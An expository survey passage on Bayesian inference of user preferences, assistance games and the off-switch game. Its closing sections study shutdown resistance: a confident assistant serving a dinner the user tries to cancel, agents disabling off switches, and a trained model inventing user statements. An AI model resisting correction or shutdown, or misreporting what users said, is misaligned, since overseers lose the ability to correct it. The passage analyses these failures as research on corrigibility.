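The assistant in the flight task can't control what evidence it gets, but an assistant that can ask questions also has to decide which ones to ask. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses questions and updates an approximate belief after each answer. The program updates the belief by maximising an evidence lower bound like VariBAD's, with the previous belief as the prior, and then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. As with BARL's training on maths problems, this explicit calculation takes place only during training, and the language model then runs without the program.

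The tests were three puzzles. In circuit decoding, the model has to work out three hidden logic circuits after asking for 18 of the 24 bits that describe them. In the film task, a simulated user with hidden weights on eight attributes compares ten pairs of films, and the model then recommends one of 40 others. In the word game, it has to find one of 40 words. Li and colleagues trained one set of models only on the program's questions and decisions, and trained another set to also write out the program's belief before each action.

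| Measure | Original model | Trained on actions only | Trained to write the belief too | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

By the benchmark's own measure of accuracy on circuits, the trained model scored 97.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model the benchmark reports, scored 39.8%. The comparison shows how much specialised training can help a small model, but not that the small model is better at inference in general, because it was trained on thousands of synthetic puzzles of the same kind.

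Writing out the belief made little difference for circuits, where most of the answer is copied from the bits already revealed, but it mattered much more for films. The questions from the model trained only on actions were fairly informative, and an exact calculation applied to its conversations recovered much of the program's success. Giving the model the program's questions barely helped. Like Gemma with the posterior in its prompt, it had the information but could not turn it into a decision.

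With a program that asked questions at random, the action-only model's success rate on circuit puzzles fell from 92% to 50%. An exact Bayesian program, despite its more accurate inference, produced a better student only on films. On circuits its student was worse, and the action-only model solved 64%. Li and colleagues suspect that the program's arbitrary choices between equally good questions were harder to predict, but they trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance. A much larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, was a poor teacher, and its student never solved a full circuit puzzle.

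A written belief can also contain an error that no later evidence corrects. In about 2% of word games, the model dropped the secret word from its list of candidates, then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The written list did not show the error because it contained no measure of confidence.

After training on two of the puzzles, the models did no better on the third than the original model, within noise. Van Steenkiste and Linzen conclude from the flight experiments that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. The puzzle results suggest a narrower reading, in which the learned skill carries over to new content but not to tasks that require different calculations. Hotels and shopping differ from flights in content, but in all three the model chooses between options after seeing earlier choices. The puzzles each require a different calculation.

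### Keeping the posterior outside the model

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and uses a separate program to infer what the user wants. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to users with no history. For example, a physical therapist who wants clinical detail and a patient who wants plain advice may both ask how to treat back pain, and neither is likely to say which they want without being asked.

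The CAPE method learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. One version sorts users into types. Suppose that "casual" and "formal" users are equally common, and that 90% of casual users but only 20% of formal ones want a conversational tone. If a new user does not want that tone, the probability that they are formal rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If 90% of formal users and 10% of casual ones want precise definitions, the probability that this user wants them rises from 0.5 to 0.81, even though CAPE has not asked about definitions. CAPE asks five questions, predicts the whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

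Bose and colleagues scored answers on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with the user's full profile. Averaged over medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions, CAPE, whose main version has only about 12,000 parameters, scored 80.8%. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5%. When two users gave different answers, CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases, and the language model in at most 28%. On mathematics, the language model asked everyone the same questions. It had to learn which preferences go together from a single score at the end of each conversation, whereas CAPE learned this directly from the profiles.

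A baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user has average preferences scored 75.5%, well above the language model. With five questions, CAPE scored about five points higher than this baseline. Most of this gain came from the learned correlations, since a version without them stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. Choosing questions based on the current belief saved only about one question compared with choosing at random.

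A program outside the model can also make the decision. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, studied personal agents that choose between tools that do the same job, such as six services for ordering coffee. After every request, simulated users told the agent whether it had picked the right tool. A local program tracked these results with LinUCB, which, much like OpTI-BFM, fits a linear model to past rewards and adds a bonus for uncertainty. LinUCB keeps an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, though not a full posterior.

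In one design, the program's preferences went into the language model's prompt, and the language model chose the tool. In another, the program chose the tool, and the language model only identified the type of request and checked whether the user had named a specific tool. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-30B after 500 requests. The users in the last column vary their choices at random, so no method could get close to 100% for them.

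| Design | User always wants the same tool for a type of request | User's choice varies |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, no history | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| Full record of successes in the prompt | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Program's preferences in the prompt | 34.1% | 26.4% |
| Program decides unless the user names a tool | 84.3% | 46.2% |

The program that supplied the preferences in the prompt had identified the user's favourite tool in 82.7% of cases, so the low score of 34.1% comes mainly from the language model failing to follow an accurate summary. The designs in which a local program decides also did best with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

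However, Gan and colleagues did not train any language model to use the statistics, so their results do not show that an outside program is better than Bayesian teaching. In the flight experiments, which are closer to such a comparison, an exact decision rule outside the model helped the Bayes-trained Gemma very little. An explicit program is the safer choice when the designer can list the options and define the feedback, because the designer can inspect its belief and the belief does not depend on whether the model follows a prompt. Training is more useful when nobody can write the program. Qiu and colleagues had no exact Bayesian assistant for web shopping, but training on flights still improved the results there.

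### From menus to open conversation

In all these experiments, the designers decided in advance what a user could want and what counted as evidence. The flight assistant had 624 hypotheses, and CAPE had 15 criteria for each question. In an open conversation, a person can want something that isn't on any list and can change their mind because of what the assistant says.

The evidence is also harder to interpret. A choice between three flights has a clear likelihood under each $\theta$, but a user who stops replying may have what they need or have given up, and these two cases require opposite updates. The flight and tool assistants also got feedback after every recommendation, which few real users would provide.

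Simulated users can hide such problems. When Bose and colleagues replaced their terse simulated users with more talkative ones, the model trained by reinforcement learning learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. The flight study provides a better check because it used 500 real people, but they only chose from lists of flights and did not talk to the assistant.

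Tsvilodub and colleagues could train probes of a model's internal beliefs because they knew the exact posterior after every round. Nobody can compute the posterior for an ordinary conversation, so the same method would have no correct belief to compare with the model's.

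## Assistants that act while the person's goal is unclear

An assistant that works alongside a person has to act before it knows what the person wants. Its actions also affect what the person does. They may wait for help, correct a mistake or do something just to show what they mean. Most methods for learning from demonstrations ignore this effect because they assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching.

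### A shared reward that only one player knows

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied a version in which the unknown is a goal, such as the folder a computer user wants to open. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the general game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or CIRL for short. It has the following parts:

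- a set of states $S$, with separate sets of actions $A^H$ for the person and $A^R$ for the assistant;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which depend on both actions;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a^H, a^R)$, which is the same for both players;
- a prior over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know, and a discount factor.

The person sees $\theta$ at the start, but the assistant never does. Both see every state and action, and the assistant has to choose its actions from this history alone.

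Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why the assistant shouldn't simply infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the game it tries to get coffee for the person. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. The robot might learn more if the person showed it where they keep the spare supplies, or if it asked what a button does.

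If we fix the person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the game becomes a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the assistant. The only hidden part of the state is $\theta$, and the person's actions are the evidence about it. After seeing $a^H$ in state $s$, the assistant updates its belief to

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}.$$

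This is the update of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with the person's action in place of the reward, and planning changes in the same way.

When the assistant updates its belief about the person's goal, it leaves out its own actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If the assistant assumes that the two of them are following a joint plan, and it has not moved so far, treating its own inaction as evidence would lead it to infer that the person has a goal for which they need no help. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) considers an assistant that gives advice, and treats the person's biases as hidden parameters along with the reward.

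The game can be very hard to solve even when the person's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve such problems. But the games in the proof are unusual, because the assistant can learn almost nothing about the goal from the person's actions until it is too late to help.

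They therefore also study an easier case, in which the person is competent alone, accepts any help that suits their goal and loses nothing from help that doesn't. Each accepted offer earns a bonus of 1. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, one that looks only one step ahead loses, on average, no more than the entropy of the prior over goals. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the task lasts.

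Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider the best pair of policies when the person can adapt to the assistant. They prove that finding this pair also reduces to solving a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator tells the person what to do for every possible $\theta$. In at least one optimal pair, the assistant's behaviour depends only on the state and its belief. This makes the problem exponentially simpler than a general cooperative game with private information, though still difficult. Real people have not agreed on a policy with a coordinator, so the optimal pair is more a standard for comparison than a prediction of what they will do.

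### Building a house from a hidden plan

The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. Its reward is 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, avoids PPO's difficulty by training the prediction of the plan separately from the choice of actions. A recurrent network reads the history of states and actions and has four outputs, or heads, which predict:

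- the action the assistant should take next;
- the return it can expect from here;
- the type of block that belongs at each location in the finished house;
- the person's next action.

The third head represents the assistant's belief about $\theta$. The simulated house plan is available during training, so the head learns by maximising the probability it gives to the true plan, a form of amortised inference. It can learn from every block the person places, even when the assistant does nothing. The grid has 1,100 locations and ten types of block, counting air, so the head outputs 11,000 probabilities instead of a distribution over all the plans.

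With this saving, the head cannot represent dependencies between locations. For example, if a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the head gives each location even odds, which doesn't capture that the blocks will match. However, once the person places a wooden block, the network receives the updated history and can change its prediction for the whole wall.

In training, AssistanceZero chooses its actions with a tree search over possible histories, as BAMCP does, but with a learned model. The search uses the third head's estimate of which blocks will earn a reward and the fourth head's prediction of what the person will do next. The first head then learns to imitate the result of the search, and the second learns to predict the return. Laidlaw and colleagues had to penalise sudden changes in the predicted plan, because the third head tended to overfit to the houses it had most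 recently been trained on.

They tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated user trained to imitate people:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated user | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | n/a |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 158 | 27.3% |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation at test time. The best version of PPO needed an additional training signal for placing correct blocks and a reward that counted only the assistant's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant could gain by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

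An assistant trained with a simulated user may fail with real people, so researchers compared eight models of the user. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. They predicted people's actions very badly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Three others learned by imitation from 18 recorded sessions with five people. These predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and they finished only 8% to 10% of a house in the same time. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with tree search. They predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation did and finished 25% or 26% in three minutes. Assistants trained with the piKL models also worked best with the other simulated users.

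With the piKL user chosen for the final tests, AssistanceZero cut the user's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help cut them only to 241. After a practice round, real people built a house four times in random order: alone, with each assistant, and with the human expert. They also ranked AssistanceZero above the imitation-trained assistant, rating their helpfulness at 3.1 and 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, and rated the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

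The imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline because it was pretrained on simulated builders and then trained on only nine recorded sessions of expert help. But the ratings show that a belief learned with a simulated user can be useful to real users. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

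### People who act to inform

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that people in an assistance game have good reason to teach the robot. A person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

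Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 of their own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In general, the combined output is worth $92(1-\theta)$ if the person makes two staples and 51 if they make one of each, so a person who slightly prefers staples should still make one of each if $\theta$ is above $41/92 \approx 0.446$. By symmetry, the upper limit is $51/92 \approx 0.554$. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would take one of each to mean that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

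In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations chosen to inform the robot also led to much less regret than expert demonstrations. The robot learned about several rewarding areas from the informative demonstrations, whereas an expert would go straight to the best area and stay there.

The robot can benefit from expecting such behaviour. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a robot that doesn't expect it will build the wrong thing whatever the person does. (An agent is corrigible if people can correct it.) A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced one scores −1.

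Let $b$ be the robot's prior probability of shape A. A person who wants A has to place their block at the side. A person who wants L can place it in either position, so if they ignore the robot's inference, they choose the side half the time. When a literal robot, which assumes that people ignore its inference, sees a block at the side, its belief in A becomes

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

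This is the highest belief in A that a single action can produce, even if the robot assumes the person never makes mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling. The robot will place its block at the side only if its belief in A is above one half, which requires a prior above 1/3. With $b = 0.2$, for example, a person who wants shape A cannot get it. If they put their block at the side, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape L. If they put their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of L and completes it with a block at the side.

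The remedy is for the robot to work out what an informative person would do. It reasons in these steps:

1. Imagine a person who ignores the robot.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to each of that person's actions, allowing for some randomness in its response.
3. Work out which action a person would choose if they expected these responses.
4. Interpret the real person's action as the choice of this informative person.

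Suppose $b = 0.2$ and a literal robot chooses Boltzmann-rationally with $\beta = 1$. It follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. A person who wants L therefore expects 1.76 from placing the first block on top and 1.32 from placing it at the side, so they choose the top. A person who wants A expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so they choose the side. A robot that reasons about these choices can conclude from a side block that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot pragmatic.

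The pragmatic robot is certain only if it assumes that the person always chooses the better action. If it assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$, its belief in A after a side block is 0.42, and it still builds L. With $\beta = 5$, the belief is 0.71, and it builds A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. Every goal must have informative actions that are not the best choice for any other goal, and taking such an action must not reduce the total reward the person and robot can still achieve. The robot then learns the goal in one step, so QMDP is correct to assume that all uncertainty is about to vanish.

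These conditions are strict. The first cannot hold if there are more goals than actions, so it fails in the Minecraft game, which has roughly 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ plans. The office supplies example does not meet the second condition, because the person with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up 0.02 to be informative.

Critics have also objected that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on their model of the person, who may not be trying to inform the robot at all. The block example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of people want shape A, and that the robot knows this and assumes they make no mistakes. The average total reward is then:

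| Robot | Person ignores the robot's inference | Person acts to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't consider what it will infer from their actions, because half of those who want L place a block at the side, which the robot misreads as a request for A. It does better on average only if more than half of all people choose their actions to inform it. If only 1% of people wanted A, this share would have to exceed 98%.

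Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. This is true in the example, where a person who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets their actions can get either shape from it, but no one can get A from the literal robot. The reply is strongest for people who use the same robot often enough to learn how it interprets them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulations of the block task, so we do not know how quickly real people would learn this.

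Designers can avoid some of this nested reasoning by letting people speak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that a person makes one plan for both themselves and the assistant, follows their own part and sometimes says part of the plan aloud. A language model estimates how likely the person's words are under each plan, and the assistant multiplies this by the likelihood of their actions. If someone asks for "the red key" when there are several, the assistant brings the one that fits where the person seems to be going. In two simulated environments, this assistant inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V, a multimodal model given the same information, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters.

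### Learning a convention together

The pragmatic robot works out in advance what a person's actions should mean. A person and an assistant could also settle on a convention through repeated interaction. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees a preference $\theta$, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

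The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The person's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of the person's actions. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, about 30 billion pairs are possible, so the players cannot try them all.

The problem can be solved approximately because it has diminishing returns. Once the assistant has useful responses to some of the person's actions, a useful response to another one helps less, since the person can already get much of what they want. Efficient algorithms can maximise functions of this type to within a factor of $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches about 0.57 per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor in these games unless RP = NP, which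 most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

In the proposed solution, the person plans for both players, carries out their half of the plan and rarely changes it. The assistant learns separately which response works best for each of the person's actions, and adapts when the plan changes. The shortfall from 0.63 times the benchmark grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a series of actions, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

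Both rates imply that the average shortfall per round falls to zero, but this may take a long time. With five actions for each player, the main term of the first bound is $25T^{3/4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The shortfall can never exceed 0.63 per round, so this bound guarantees nothing until about 2.4 million rounds.

The setting also differs from most uses of an assistant because the person has to follow the prescribed algorithm and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. Preferences may change over time, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case where one preference persists through a long interaction, which is closer to an assistant getting to know a new user.

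### When the assistant should let a person stop it

The literal robot with a low prior for shape A could not be corrected through any action in the game. A person could still prevent the wrong shape by switching the robot off, if the robot lets them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, and does not know $U$. It has three options:

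- act immediately, bypassing the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that $U$ is 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, like a block in the Minecraft game. Acting immediately earns $2p - 1$ on average. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting earns $p$ on average, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. This is more than either other option earns, unless the robot already knows whether the action is good. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studies a similar version in which the person's preference and rationality are each binary.

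Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any distribution of $U$. A rational person's decision gives the robot free information about the objective, which cannot lower the expected return of an agent that uses it properly. The robot therefore keeps its off switch without a separate instruction.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then earns

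$$p(1 - \varepsilon) - (1 - p)\varepsilon = p - \varepsilon.$$

This is higher than $2p - 1$ only if $\varepsilon < 1 - p$. (It is better than switching off if $\varepsilon < p$.) A robot should therefore defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. With a person who is wrong 5% of the time, the comparison is:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting immediately | Waiting for the person |
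|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A robot that is certain about $U$ defers only to a person who never makes a mistake. If $\varepsilon$ is one half, the person switches the robot off at random, so their choice carries no information and waiting is never better than the best alternative.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the probability $\pi(U)$ that the person allows the action rise smoothly with its value. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

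$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's choice responds strongly to how good the action is. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

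### The objection from confidence

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that an agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. As evidence accumulates, $p$ approaches 1 for the actions the assistant thinks best. Eventually $1 - p$ falls below any realistic error rate, and the assistant stops deferring. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this objection between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers.

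One reply is that an assistant with an accurate belief should stop deferring. In the last row of the table, waiting would leave the person 0.04 worse off per decision, because they would stop more good actions than bad ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that if people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that always follows their instructions.

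This reply fails if the assistant is confident in the wrong objective. The dinner assistant overestimated the user's reliability and assigned probability $p = 0.996$ to the user liking spice, although the orders were typical of someone who did not. Suppose the user now tries to cancel a spicy dinner, which we again value at 1 or −1. The attempt to cancel is also evidence, but it outweighs the assistant's belief only if the user's error probability $\varepsilon$ is less than $1 - p$, the same condition as before. Under the assistant's assumed $\beta$ of 5, $\varepsilon = 1/(1 + e^5) \approx 0.007$. This is more than $1 - p = 0.004$, so according to its own model, the assistant should serve the dinner anyway.

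The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the same point with the example of an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If the user asks for chocolate, the assistant may decide that the user is biased against admitting to plain tastes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs several examples where a programmer's error in the parameterised reward function removes the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The assistant may therefore be least willing to defer when something has gone wrong, which is usually why a person tries to shut it down.

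Designers could respond by making the assistant more uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person is only boundedly rational, and recommends against machine learning models that ignore it. This does not show that uncertainty is sufficient, and adding it artificially can make the assistant less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. A larger variance strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

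Even a robot with accurate uncertainty about $U$ may resist being switched off. The off-switch game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports an extension by Garber and colleagues in which information that only one side has can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

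Other researchers therefore want deference that does not rely on uncertainty about the objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate utility terms for safety, including one for whether the off switch still works. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the assistance game and requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about outcomes do not influence each other.

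A separate rule to defer makes the assistant less useful when its confidence is justified, so the rule's value depends on how often that confidence is misplaced. With the person who is wrong 5% of the time and an assistant that is 99% sure, always waiting loses 0.04 per decision if the assistant's confidence is justified. If its model of the person is worthless and its action is as likely to be bad as good, acting gains 0 on average and waiting gains 0.45. Always waiting is therefore better if the chance of a worthless model is above about 8%. An assistant that included this chance in its own belief would wait without a rule, because its overall $p$ would then fall below 0.95. The rule is useful for assistants whose hypotheses leave out the possibility that their model is wrong.
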